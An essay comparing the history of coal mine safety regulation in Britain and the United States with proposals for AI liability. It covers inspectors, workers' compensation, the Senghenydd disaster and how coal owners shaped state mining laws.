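# Coal regulation and mine safety as a comparison for governing AI

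## What the comparison between coal and AI claims

Explosions and roof falls in coal mines killed some miners immediately. Coal dust gave others black lung, an incurable disease that takes years to develop, and coal smoke harmed people who had never been near a mine. From the 1840s on, governments in Britain and the United States tried to reduce these harms. They sent inspectors underground, changed the law on who pays for an injury, limited dust and smoke, made companies publish their safety records and occasionally prosecuted the people in charge. Mine owners fought many of these measures and helped write others.

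Lawmakers similarly have to decide who pays when an artificial intelligence (AI) model does damage. A small number of companies, the frontier AI developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. The argument from coal is that mining became safer when the law made mine owners bear the cost of the harm they caused, so AI will become safer if the law makes developers do the same. The historical claim may be false. Even if it is true, the conclusion about AI could be wrong, because most of the people an AI developer might hurt do not work for it, unlike the miners in a colliery.

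### Who draws lessons for AI from older industries

Few people have developed the coal comparison in detail. Those who want AI developers to pay for harm usually argue from law and economics instead. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that nobody can make a developer pay after an uninsurable catastrophe, so the law should charge developers for creating the risk of one when their systems cause smaller, related harms. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls liability the most suitable tool for many AI risks. An analysis in Lawfare gives liability a secondary role and favors regulation if only one of the two can be chosen.

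Some writing about AI mentions coal only in passing. A HeraldNet opinion column, *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage*, uses fossil fuels as its example of an industry that escaped paying for its side effects, but it proposes taxing AI for its damage to the climate. The economist Simon Johnson brought up coal in a 2023 interview about AI, *What 1000 years of history can teach us about making the economy of AI work for everyone*. To show how long workers waited for a share of industrial prosperity, he described the small children who pushed coal carts underground in the 1840s and the witnesses who openly told a royal commission that the industry could not exist without child labor. MIT's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of his work with Daron Acemoglu, concludes that workers will need political and bargaining power to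 get a share of the gains from AI, which is a different claim from one about charging mine owners for accidents.

Nuclear technology has attracted far more attention than coal as a comparison for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear analogy and found that an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The coal comparison can be defended in the same way. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) considers the Industrial Revolution alongside nuclear technology and includes pollution among the costs that have a counterpart in AI.

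*Historical Lessons for AI Regulation* (Lindsey, 2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, covers older laws in much more detail. It was prompted by Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on very large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lindsey thinks the bill repeated the mistakes of early laws on steamboats, food and road vehicles. Congress first required steamboat inspections in 1838 but let locally appointed inspectors decide what was safe. In 1852 the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, was lost. A second Act that year specified boiler materials and pressure tests. But enforcement stayed local, and in 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, running on a badly patched boiler, blew up and killed more than 1,700 people. There was no national inspection service until 1871.

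The food laws of 1906 offer a lesson about industry influence, because the largest meatpackers came to accept federal inspection on condition that taxpayers funded it. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a man with a flag to walk ahead of them. Lindsey blames the act for setting back the British car industry, but cites commentators rather than measurements. The note concludes that AI needs expert regulators, central oversight and rules that can change with the technology.

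Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI*, which predates today's large models, recommends regulating a technology's effects on people rather than the technology itself. It points out that governments regulated railway rates and worker safety, not tracks and switches. Steamboat regulation is evidence against this approach because, by Lindsey's account, the 1852 Act did make the industry safer, and a rule about boiler plate regulates the technology directly. The paper also treats slow progress towards human-like AI as reassuring, but that reassurance no longer holds.

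A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, draws lessons for AI from energy and climate policy instead. It argues that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies acting early, that data-centre builders should offer host communities real benefits, and that a public fund could invest part of AI's profits. It also wants governments to plan for displaced workers, as they should for people who depend on coal, oil and gas. The article concedes that the federal government has not adopted some policies that researchers favour, including carbon prices, the textbook way of charging an industry for harm.

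In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) re-examine the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters, among others. They argue that people knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. That gives some support to changing what carelessness costs. But they distrust any single remedy, and they warn that firms can follow risk management procedures without reducing any risk.

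These works do not settle whether firms that had to pay for injuries then injured fewer people. Asking that question about coal requires a little economics.

### What it means to make an owner pay

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. To internalise the cost is to make whoever causes it bear it, so that they consider it when making decisions. A mine owner who saves money on roof supports and pays nothing to the widows of miners killed by roof falls leaves others to bear the cost of those deaths. One can object that miners take the job knowing the danger, perhaps for a higher wage. Where wages do rise with danger, the owner already bears part of the cost, but the miners still have no say in how much the owner spends on safety.

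Judge Learned Hand gave the standard test of whether a precaution is worth taking in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Take the precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same test to AI, where B might be the cost of content filters or of a human overseer.

Suppose a mine owner can set a timber prop for $2. Without it, the roof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on the man working below, which would cost his family $10,000. With it, the roof holds. The expected loss without the prop, P × L, is $10, which is more than the prop costs, so the prop is worth setting. An owner who thinks only of money will decide based on how much of the $10,000 he expects to pay.

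| Share of the loss the owner pays | Expected bill without the prop | Cost of the prop | Cheaper choice for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $10 | $2 | Set the prop |
| A tenth | $1 | $2 | Leave it out |
| None | $0 | $2 | Leave it out |

The roof is equally dangerous in every row. The owner's choice changes when his share of the loss is one fifth, because his expected bill then equals the price of the prop. An owner who pays a tenth would still buy a prop that cost 50 cents. Partial payment therefore removes only the precautions that cost more than the owner's share of the expected loss but less than the whole expected loss.

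The liability rule largely determines that share. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if the victim shows a lack of reasonable care, and Hand's test is one way to define reasonable. If courts worked perfectly, an owner who left out the $2 prop would lose every case, so he would set it. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whether or not he was careless. The two rules differ when no worthwhile precaution would have prevented the accident. Suppose only a $15 steel arch could hold the roof. Hand's test does not require the arch, so under negligence the owner owes the family nothing, while under strict liability he pays for the death anyway. Strict liability still will not lead him to buy the arch, but it gives him a reason to look for a cheaper one or to keep men out of that part of the mine.

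All this assumes that the law is enforced as written. Regulatory capture is control of a law or its enforcement by the industry that the law is meant to restrain. Owners who have captured a legislature can get their share of the loss set at a tenth, and a friendly inspector can overlook the missing prop. In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2006) examined whether large American employers subverted workplace safety reform in this way between 1869 and 1930, when nearly all the states moved from negligence liability to workers' compensation.

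### Crawford's case from the factories

Jason Crawford's essay *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, on his site The Roots of Progress, makes the strongest general case for liability. The essay is about factories, not AI. It mentions coal mainly to note that, of more than 50,000 strikes recorded in the American building and coal trades in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, only eleven were directly about safety.

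In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 526 people died in work accidents in the year to June 1907. Employers seldom paid much. A worker who sued could lose if he had been careless, if a fellow worker was at fault, or if the danger was a known part of the job. Crawford cites an estimate that one in eight of those who sued received anything. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, by Mark Aldrich, the economist on whose work Crawford mostly relies, reports that in surveys from about 1900, roughly half of fatally injured workers' cases brought some payment. The two figures count different people, but by either one employers bore only a fraction of the loss. At one in eight, the employer's expected bill for the missing prop is $1.25, so he still doesn't install it.

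Workers' compensation gave workers a payment on a fixed scale for almost every work injury, regardless of fault, in exchange for giving up the right to sue. Germany adopted it in 1884, Britain in 1897 and most American states in the 1910s. In the United States, the amount a company paid for a death rose from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand, and insurance premiums in many cases rose as much as fivefold. According to Crawford, companies then stopped fighting claims and hired safety engineers, who put guards on machines and invented locks that kept a machine from starting without its guard. Insurers also sent their own inspectors. In steel, injuries per million hours worked fell from 80.8 in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939.

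State inspection had done little by comparison. States typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand shops, and juries often acquitted the manufacturers. Crawford concludes that putting a price on the harm and leaving firms to find the remedy worked better than anything he can imagine a legislature or agency designing.

The essay is persuasive about how the mechanism works but less so about how much it achieved. Some of the fall in injuries came from lower staff turnover and shorter hours. The essay reports that, after allowing for both, Aldrich credits safety technology and practice with a reduction of about half between 1926 and 1945. US Steel, DuPont and other large companies started safety programmes early, some of them before the new laws. The essay does not compare factories covered by compensation with similar factories that were not, and one inspector per thousand shops is too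 few to test whether inspection works. In American coal mines, fatal accidents became more frequent after compensation began.

Evidence from coal mining supports the weaker claim that mines respond when accidents become more expensive. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a working paper, treats a disaster as a shock that raises the expected cost of future accidents at other mines nearby. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 per cent and productivity fell by 11 per cent. Based on published estimates of the value of a life, the lost output was worth 2.51 times the safety gained, so by Hand's test the mines had taken too much precaution. However, a disaster can bring more inspections as well as fear of liability, so the result does not isolate the effect of liability.

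Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, draws the opposite lesson from American history in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025). In the mid-twentieth century, a group of judges and scholars extended strict liability to consumer products, expecting manufacturers to compete on safety. Ball calls the outcome a failure. Malpractice premiums rose 30 per cent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and vaccine makers left the market. He grants that the evidence on lives saved is mixed, and he sees the same arguments in today's calls for AI liability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, also criticises faulty analogies.

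The two histories conflict less than they might seem to. Ball objects to open-ended lawsuits before juries. Crawford admires a fixed scale of payments that replaced lawsuits, and he says he has grown suspicious of any system in which the injured person has to sue. "Make them pay" describes both lawsuits and fixed payments, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

### Three groups of victims

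Crawford deliberately leaves out illness from dust and chemicals. That simplification may be tolerable for factories, but coal's victims fall into three groups, and the remedies differed for each.

Miners are easiest to compensate when their injuries are immediate. The date, place and employer are known, and compensation can come due while the manager who left out a roof prop is still running the mine.

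It is much harder to hold anyone responsible for black lung. A miner may have worked for several owners, no single shift caused the disease, and the company may have closed by the time a doctor finds it. The loss is as large as in a roof fall, but an owner deciding whether to spend money on dust control can expect to pay little of it. Governments responded by limiting the dust in the air and paying benefits to miners who were already ill.

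Unlike miners, members of the public harmed by coal smoke could not bargain over wages or strike. An earlier article in Resources uses an International Monetary Fund estimate that air pollution from coal, excluding carbon dioxide, cost $5.50 per gigajoule of energy. At about 22 gigajoules a ton, that is $121 a ton. For the 738 million short tons that American mines produced in 2016, the total is roughly $89 billion, or $1.8 million for each of about 50,000 mining jobs. This is a crude estimate, but no court could have traced the damage from particular chimneys to particular people, and governments relied on bans, emission limits and pollution markets. Some AI harms may be more like coal smoke than the collapse of a mine roof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expresses doubt that existing liability law suits them, partly because they are hard to trace to specific design choices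 and several companies share the responsibility.

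## Mine inspection in Britain, 1842 to 1913

Parliament provided for mine inspectors in 1842 and gave them power over safety underground in 1850. It did not make mine owners pay for every injury until 1897, when it passed a workers' compensation law. Murray and Silvestre report in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that the British fatality rate fell from 41.7 deaths per 10,000 workers in 1854 to 12.0 in 1903. Historians disagree about how much of that fall was due to the inspectors, because lamps and ventilation were also improving.

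### Firedamp and the safety lamp

Coal seams give off methane, which miners called firedamp. It explodes only when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the air. Within that range a candle can set it off, because each layer of burning gas ignites the next. The blast can also throw coal dust into the air, where it burns too. Miners who survived the flames often suffocated in the afterdamp, the poisonous gases left by the explosion. According to Boyd's 1879 history *Coal Mines Inspection*, John Buddle, the leading colliery manager in the north of England, thought the fire itself caused only a quarter of the deaths.

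After an explosion killed 92 people at Felling in 1812, a society formed in Sunderland to look for ways to prevent such disasters and asked the chemist Humphry Davy to help. In 1815 he designed a lamp with fine wire gauze around the flame. Firedamp could enter and burn inside the lamp, but the metal carried away so much heat that the gas outside did not ignite. Miners could also use the lamp to detect gas, and the Pitt Rivers Museum describes it as primarily a methane detector.

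The safety lamp was safe only if its gauze was fine enough and undamaged. In 1851 an inspector found Yorkshire lamps with 550 to 600 holes to the square inch instead of 780. The early lamps also went out in moving air, which became a problem as ventilation improved. Murray and Silvestre report that a miner whose lamp went out had to walk as much as three miles to relight it, or risk relighting it where he stood. A House of Commons committee warned in 1852 that in a badly ventilated mine the lamp was "a lure to danger".

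Recorded deaths rose after the safety lamp came in. An earlier Commons committee, in 1835, counted 447 deaths in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after. Buddle had told the House of Lords in 1829 that more miners were dying. He blamed deeper and larger mines, and the digging out of the coal pillars left to hold up the roof, which he said would have been impossible without the lamp. If he was right, owners used part of the gain in safety to get more coal, and the miners bore the added risk.

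Buddle ran collieries himself, so he is a good witness to what owners did with the safety lamp. The death counts are much weaker evidence. The earlier total is too low because coroners seldom held inquests on miners before 1814, and neither total is adjusted for output. Recorded deaths rose by a fifth, so if output rose by more than that, deaths per ton fell. The lamp may have saved many lives even though owners used it partly to mine more coal.

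### From one inspector to twelve

The UK Parliament's *Mines and Collieries Act 1842* followed a royal commission's report on women and children in the mines. It barred women, girls and boys under ten from working underground, but did nothing about accidents. It also allowed inspectors to enter any mine by day or night. According to *The Inspectorate*, a chapter in a 1999 history of the Gresford mining disaster, the government appointed one man, Seymour Tremenheere, for about 2,000 mines, and he stayed on the surface. The coal owner Lord Londonderry had said he would tell any inspector who went down a pit that "you may remain there". Women were still working underground in South Wales in 1851.

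Explosions continued, and after a House of Lords inquiry, the 1850 Act gave inspectors the power to examine the workings and required owners to report every fatal accident. Four inspectors had to cover about 1,200 collieries in England and Wales. They were instructed not to enforce any particular method of ventilation. Boyd writes that in the early years they visited a colliery only after a fatal accident there. But they produced the first reliable count of deaths in the mines, about a thousand a year.

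Mine owners strongly influenced the 1855 Act. Its safety rules were drawn up at a London meeting of 49 owners' representatives, six inspectors and four workmen's delegates. The Act set seven general rules for every colliery, and each colliery also had to have special rules approved by the Home Secretary, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Mines Inspectorate and predecessors*. An owner who broke the rules faced a fine of up to £5, plus £1 for each day he ignored an inspector's notice, while a miner who broke his colliery's special rules could be imprisoned for three months. The government then increased the number of inspectors from six to twelve.

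Inspectors could give warnings, but they had trouble getting anyone punished. In 1856 an explosion killed 114 people at Cymmer in South Wales, where the inspector had cautioned the owners about ventilation four years earlier. The inquest jury accused the manager and several subordinates of manslaughter, but the assize court acquitted them on technical grounds. Local magistrates were also reluctant to convict. The 1860 Act, which made inspection permanent, barred mine owners and their close relations from judging cases brought under it.

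Miners suspected the inspectors of siding with the owners, and some historians have raised the possibility of regulatory capture. According to *‘Dancing in the halls of the rich’?* (2023), inspectors were closer to managers and owners than to miners in status, background and engineering experience. The coal owners in one district gave their inspector a gold snuff-box after he had settled new special rules with them, but this is poor evidence that he had been lenient, because the two sides had argued so hotly over the rules that they needed arbitration.

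### Hartley and the managers' certificates

On 16 January 1862 the cast-iron beam of the pumping engine at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland snapped, and about 20 tons of it fell down the shaft. It was the colliery's only shaft. A wooden partition divided it, with fresh air going down one side and stale air coming up the other, so the wreckage blocked both the way out and the air supply. All 204 men trapped below suffocated.

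Parliament passed a law the same year that required every colliery to have at least two exits and gave existing mines time to comply. Some people argued from past statistics that such an accident was unlikely to happen again, but owners accepted the expense without much protest. The rule was also unusually easy to enforce, because an inspector could check whether a mine had a second exit far more easily than whether its ventilation had been adequate the week before.

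Parliament took another ten years to pass the next major Act. Miners formed a national association in 1863 and petitioned for stricter laws, and in 1866 an explosion at the Oaks Colliery in Yorkshire killed about 360 people. The miners also complained about incompetent managers, with good reason. In 1861 the overman in charge underground at a Welsh colliery where thirteen men had died told the inquest that he could not read, write or speak English.

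The 1872 Act required the manager of a mine to hold a certificate of competence, which he could lose for gross neglect. It also tightened the rules on blasting, and the government gave each inspector an assistant. One inspector estimated that the Act added eightpence to the cost of a ton of coal. The threat of losing a certificate was slow to take effect. When MPs complained in 1878 that managers had kept theirs after two explosions that together killed about 400 men, the Home Secretary acknowledged that most people considered that part of the law a dead letter.

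The Act also made owners responsible for seeing that the roof was secure. Some tried to use their special rules to pass this duty back to the miners. The mining engineer George Elliot compared the north of England, where owners had the roof propped with timber, with South Wales, where they left the propping to the miners. Roof falls killed 1.3 people per half-million tons of coal in the north and 3.2 in South Wales. Differences in the rock may explain part of the gap, but one would also expect a gap if being paid by the amount of coal they dug led miners to skimp on propping.

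### What brought the death rate down

Boyd published annual averages for the first 25 years of underground inspection. The table converts his figures to deaths per 10,000 workers.

| Period | Deaths a year | Deaths per million tons | Deaths per 10,000 workers | Explosion deaths per 10,000 workers | Roof-fall deaths per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1851–60 | 1,002 | 13.9 | 41 | 9.9 | 15.3 |
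| 1861–70 | 1,063 | 10.9 | 33 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| 1871–75 | 1,101 | 8.7 | 23 | 4.1 | 9.5 |

The last explosion rate comes from Boyd's totals because the rate he printed does not match them. Deaths rose slightly, while the risk to each miner fell by more than two fifths. Boyd credited the Acts with much of the improvement, but he had no usable figures from before 1850 for comparison.

The historian Oliver MacDonagh also credited inspection. He argued that deaths had fallen from explosions, which inspectors could help prevent, and risen from roof falls, which they could not. Boyd's figures support only half of this. Roof falls' share of all deaths rose from 38 to 41 per cent, but the risk of dying in a roof fall dropped by more than a third.

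Murray and Silvestre think historians have paid too much attention to laws and too little to lamps, fans and safer explosives. H. S. Jevons, who wrote a history of the coal trade in 1915, dated effective inspection from 1872. Murray and Silvestre say the British death rate had already fallen by more than half by then. Boyd's averages show a smaller fall, to 57 per cent of the 1850s level by 1871–75. Either way, much of the improvement came too early for the 1872 Act to have caused it. Murray and Silvestre also quote the historian Catherine Mills, who found that the Act produced no significant decline in deaths, and cite work by Peter Bartrip and Sandra Burman on the lack of effect of employers' liability law in Britain.

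Murray and Silvestre's statistical test covers France and Prussia because they could not find comparable figures on British technology. It uses 54 yearly observations, from 1880 to 1899 for France and 1867 to 1900 for Prussia. They compared deaths per 10,000 workers with the number of ventilation fans in use, allowing for coal output, coal prices, the passage of time and fixed differences between the countries. They also marked the years after an 1884 French law made it easier for miners to form unions and an 1892 Prussian law required closer inspection.

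Murray and Silvestre found that fans were associated with fewer deaths from explosions but no change in deaths from roof falls, as expected if fans mattered. The Prussian law was associated with fewer deaths from roof falls and, in a second version of the test using year-to-year changes, with fewer deaths of every kind. The French results were mixed, possibly because miners formed unions first in the most dangerous pits.

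The estimated effect is implausibly large. In the simplest version of the analysis, each extra fan is associated with 0.15 fewer explosion deaths per 10,000 workers. The average rate was 3.8, so about 25 more fans would have eliminated these deaths, yet the Ruhr alone added nearly 300. The number of fans grew steadily, as did much else in mining, and 54 observations are too few to separate their effects cleanly, so the result is better evidence that fans helped than of how much they helped.

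The effects of technology and law are hard to separate, because governments also promoted safer equipment. Belgium made a better lamp compulsory in 1851, and several governments paid for the laboratories that tested lamps and explosives. In Britain the Acts required adequate ventilation, and by 1876 the mines had about 200 fans of the leading Belgian design. Nobody has shown how many of those fans owners would have bought without the law. The evidence counts against the idea that a few inspectors made the mines safe by visiting them, and with 300 collieries each they could hardly have done so.

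### The 1911 Act and Senghenydd

Inspection eventually became more than a token effort. The Home Office appointed a chief inspector in 1908, and by 1929 there were 106 inspectors. They made 18,692 underground inspections that year, about 176 each, according to Hansard (1930). Congress did not send federal inspectors into American coal mines until 1941.

By then coal dust had become a central concern. In 1901 an explosion killed 82 men at the Universal Colliery in Senghenydd, South Wales, and the official report recommended regularly watering the roads, roofs and sides of dusty mines. In 1906 an explosion at Courrières in northern France killed 1,099 people, after French engineers had believed for decades that dust could not explode without firedamp. The Coal Mines Act of 1911 required British owners to control dust, take precautions with electrical equipment, and be able to reverse the flow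 of air to draw smoke away from trapped men.

On 14 October 1913 the Universal Colliery exploded again. It killed 439 men and boys, the most in any British mining disaster, and a rescuer died two days later. Museum Wales' *Senghenydd Disaster* and Glamorgan Archives' *A Dangerous Business* both give the figure of 439. The chief inspector, R. A. S. Redmayne, held an inquiry that lasted almost a month. Northern Mine Research Society's *Universal. Senghenydd, Glamorganshire* follows his report and describes these breaches of the Act:

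- The company had not finished the work needed to reverse the air. The deadline was 1 January 1913, and the inspector had extended it twice, finally to 30 September.
- Workers cleared coal dust from the floors but not from the roof and sides.
- The safety lamps had a type of glass that the government had not approved.
- The men who relit lamps underground had no written authority to do so.
- The manager had not signed the record of air measurements, which was also in the wrong form.

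Redmayne also doubted that the firemen, who checked for gas before each shift, were doing their job properly. One of them had 80 minutes to examine 44 working places, less than two minutes for each. Redmayne thought that a roof fall had probably released gas and that sparks from the electric signalling wires or from falling rock had set it off. After signalling sparks caused an explosion at nearby Bedwas in 1912, an inspector had written to warn mine owners throughout South Wales. Redmayne found "a disquieting laxity in the management of the mine", although he praised the manager, Edward Shaw, for his courage during the rescue.

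The inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death. Shaw faced 17 charges and the company four, but most of them failed, according to The Conversation's *Senghenydd colliery disaster*. The court fined Shaw £24 and the company £10, with costs of five guineas (£5 5s). *Each man's life was worth 1sh 1d 1/2d* (Wilkinson, 2014) gives the same amounts and says the company was fined for failing to fit reversible fans. A local newspaper put the price of a miner's life at 1s 1¼d, which is roughly Shaw's fine divided by the number of dead. Including the company's fine raises the figure to about 1s 6½d. The two fines together equalled about 4½d for each of the 1,800 tons of coal the colliery produced in a day.

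The company was fined £10 plus costs for missing the deadline on its fan. The disaster cost it far more, because the pit stayed shut until the end of November and the company paid compensation for the dead, recorded in a 1915 statement held by Glamorgan Archives. But it would have owed that compensation even if it had obeyed every rule.

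## How coal owners shaped American state safety laws, 1869 to 1930

Until Congress sent federal inspectors into the mines in 1941, the states made the safety rules for American coal mines. Pennsylvania passed the first mine safety law in 1869, and Virginia was the last important coal state to pass one, in 1912. Miners, many of them immigrants who knew about inspection from Britain, demanded these laws. Owners resisted, and where they lost they often influenced what the law required and who enforced it. Fishback concludes that the large coal companies mostly tried to keep regulation weak. He relies as much on events in particular states as on his statistics, and Colorado does not fully fit his conclusion.

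### The first state laws

In 1869 the union of Pennsylvania's anthracite (hard coal) miners sent lobbyists to the state legislature. According to Kerr's *The Movement for State Regulation of Coal Mines in the 19th Century*, legislators limited the resulting law to Schuylkill County after hearing that the mines in Luzerne County were not dangerous. That September a fire at Avondale, in Luzerne County, blocked a mine's only exit and suffocated 110 men and boys. In 1870 the legislature extended the law to all anthracite mines and required a second exit, as Britain had done after the Hartley disaster.

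One owner argued that the new law was unconstitutional and lost, but delaying a case worked better. *From the Molly Maguires to the United Mine Workers* reports an inspector's complaint that one of his suits had dragged on for a year and a half and had lost its effect by then. In 1872 a court refused to stop work at a mine with a single exit because the miners entered it by a tunnel and the law mentioned only slopes and shafts.

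Ohio's coal owners argued that the state did not need inspectors, because a mine with bad air would lose its best workers. Andrew Roy, a Scottish-born miner, took air samples from three mines where the men had complained, and a medical college found that none of the samples could support life. The state senate passed the miners' bill unanimously in 1872, but a coal operator in the lower house had every inspection provision removed. Ohio created an inspectorate in 1874 and gave Roy the job. Four years later, a governor allied with the operators appointed another man, who visited no mines and sued no companies. Roy returned to the post in 1880.

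States often passed safety laws only after a disaster. Illinois left enforcement to county surveyors until 69 men drowned in a mine near Braidwood in 1883. Wyoming's legislators had let several bills die, but a second fatal explosion at one mine persuaded them to act when they met days later in 1886, according to WyoFile's *The Most Dangerous Occupation*.

### Two ways to bend a law

The Ohio operators followed what Fishback calls a defensive strategy, in which a large firm tries to stop a safety law, then to narrow it, then to keep it underfunded or get a friendly inspector appointed. But a large firm may support the law if it will hurt smaller rivals more. A ventilation fan or a qualified foreman adds less to the cost of a ton of coal in a mine with 200 men than in one with 20, and a firm that already has both has no added expense when the state requires them in every mine.

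Reformers may also have imposed the laws on large firms against their will. Each explanation predicts something different about states with large mines:

| Explanation | Chance of passing a law | Range of safety rules | Inspection budget per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms resisted | Lower | Narrower | Smaller |
| Large firms wanted to burden rivals | Higher | Wider | Larger |
| Reformers imposed the law | Higher | Wider | Uncertain |

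The comparison can show resistance, but it does less to show whether a law was a victory for reformers or a plan to burden rivals. Pennsylvania's inspectors praised the big Philadelphia and Reading company in 1879 for telling its foremen to obey them, and had more trouble with the small independent operators. The company may have welcomed the law as a burden on its competitors, or it may only have been able to afford to comply.

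*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) offers a reason why large firms would fight lawsuits harder than inspection. The damages at stake grow with the size of the firm, but the cost of subverting a court does not, so beyond a certain size a firm spends less by subverting the court than by paying damages. The paper defines subversion broadly, to include hiring lawyers to delay a case as well as bribing or intimidating a judge.

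Let C be the cost of a precaution for each unit of a firm's size, S the firm's size, and q the extra chance of being penalised if it skips the precaution. The penalty has to be at least S × C / q to change the firm's behaviour. If X is the cost of subverting the law, the penalty works only when

S × C / q < X

In the earlier example, a roof prop costs $2, and leaving it out creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. Damages must be at least $2,000 to make the prop worth buying, but a $20 fine is enough if an inspector would catch the owner one time in ten. In a mine a hundred times larger, with the precaution and possible accident scaled to match, the required damages rise to $200,000 and the required fine to $2,000. If escaping either penalty costs $50,000, the small owner installs the prop under either system. The large owner subverts the court but obeys the inspector, because avoiding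 a $2,000 fine is not worth $50,000.

Regulation is wasteful in Glaeser and Shleifer's model because the inspector cannot tell which firms need the precaution and makes them all take it. They therefore prefer courts where subverting the law is expensive, regulation where it is moderately expensive, and neither where it is cheap, since firms would get around any rule. They use the model to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917, as companies grew.

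Most mining accidents killed only one or two men, but Glaeser and Shleifer argue that even a small case could be worth corrupting a court over, because losing it sets a precedent for the next. However, Fishback and Shawn Kantor found hardly any documented bribery of judges or juries in work injury cases, so the argument has to rest on better lawyers, delay and influence over who became a judge.

The model also assumes that an inspector is more likely to catch a missing precaution than it is to cause an accident, and that a fine then follows. State mine inspectors could not impose fines themselves; they had to persuade a prosecutor to bring a case and then win it in court. Glaeser and Shleifer think that firms find it harder to subvert a court when a powerful regulator is suing than when a single victim is. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* replies that firms can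 subvert regulators as well as courts, and that neither is always the better choice. The mine inspectors' record, described below, supports this reply.

### What the size of mines predicted

To test the three explanations, Fishback first looked at when 24 coal states passed their first mining laws, counting Pennsylvania's anthracite field separately. States with larger mines tended to act earlier, but they also had more miners and more union chapters. Once he allowed for both, mine size had no clear effect. An increase of about nine union chapters (one standard deviation) raised the probability that a state would adopt a law in a given year by 40 to 47 per cent. Large firms either did not care about the first laws or failed to stop them.

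The union result is based on limited data. The union chapters were counted in 1880, when seven of the 25 coalfields already had laws, and those laws may have encouraged miners to organise. Most coalfields had no chapters, while Pennsylvania and Ohio had about three quarters of the total. The dates of the laws are also uncertain. For example, Fishback puts Iowa's first law in 1873 and Kerr puts it in 1880. Still, Kerr's account of miners lobbying in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Illinois makes it likely that unions mattered.

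Fishback's second test covers 23 states that mined bituminous (soft) coal, in 1902, 1910, 1920 and 1930. He counted how many of thirteen safety rules each state had adopted and calculated its inspection budget per worker. He compared each state with itself over time, after removing changes common to all of them. When the average mine in a state grew by about 36 workers (one standard deviation), the state's inspection budget fell by 64 cents per worker in 1967 dollars. This was a large drop, since most states had spent less than $2 per worker in 1902. Without the adjustments for state and year, the drop is only 18 cents and could easily be due to chance.

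States with larger mines also had slightly narrower laws, with about 0.4 fewer rules. This result is weak, because a gap this large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

A smaller inspection budget per worker does not necessarily mean worse inspection. If an inspector needs a day to visit a mine, whatever its size, ten mines with 100 men each need half as many visits as twenty mines with 50 men each. The state with larger mines can then spend half as much per worker and inspect every mine just as often. Fishback acknowledges this, but points out that reformers were asking for larger budgets per worker and that larger budgets were associated with fewer accidents. Neither point shows that states with large mines visited them less often. A count of visits per mine would be better evidence, but he does not have one. He reports that several states employed too few inspectors to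 make the visits their own laws required.

Strong unions did not bring larger inspection budgets either. In Illinois, where 94 per cent of miners belonged to the United Mine Workers, the state spent 81 cents per worker on inspection in 1930. Among the other states with figures, only Kentucky spent less. Fishback suggests that the union had lost faith in inspectors and preferred to bargain with employers over safety.

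He also tested whether large explosions led to broader laws or bigger budgets, and found little effect. This is surprising given Avondale and Braidwood. Perhaps a disaster could get a state to pass its first law but did less to get the law extended or properly funded.

### West Virginia and Colorado

After a series of explosions, the West Virginia Legislature passed a new mining law in February 1907, which mine operators played a major part in shaping. One section required operators to adopt rules for running their mines and set a penalty for breaking them, much like the special rules in British collieries. That December an explosion at Monongah killed at least 361 miners. The chief mine inspector pressed for stricter rules, but a committee that had studied the explosions reported that changing the law would do no good, and the legislature rejected all of the inspector's proposals.

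In 1908 the operators got John Laing, who owned several mines, appointed chief inspector. He later headed a coal operators' association. A district inspector said in 1908 that some operators would try to get an inspector removed rather than obey the law. In 1919 the governor said that inspectors' pay was "less than that of men who drive mules", and coal companies hired inspectors away for 50 to 100 per cent more.

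Reformers hoped to overcome this resistance through uniform laws in every state and a federal Bureau of Mines, though the Bureau had no power to compel anyone. Graebner (1976) found in *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* that both had minimal effect. Fishback relies on Graebner's history for much of this account.

Colorado is harder to interpret. Its mines killed workers at about twice the national rate between 1884 and 1912, according to History Colorado. The dry air made dust explosions more likely, and operators skimped on sprinkling the dust with water. But the Colorado Inspector of Coal Mines reported in the *Seventh Biennial Report* in 1897 that nearly all the operators had readily complied with the law. Explosions killed more than 200 men in 1910. In 1913 the state adopted a new law drafted by a committee that large operators dominated, and it largely made their existing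 practices mandatory.

Fishback treats the 1913 law as an example of the defensive strategy. It fits the other strategy at least as well, because companies that get their own practices written into law raise their competitors' costs without raising their own. Colorado also did not underfund its inspectors. Its inspection budget rose from $1.50 per worker in 1902 to $4.04 in 1930, more than in most states, and by then it had nine of the thirteen rules on Fishback's list. The industry paid for its own inspectors through a tax on coal mines, which supplied nearly all of the inspection department's new income in 1921 (Dalrymple 1922, *Ninth Annual Report*).

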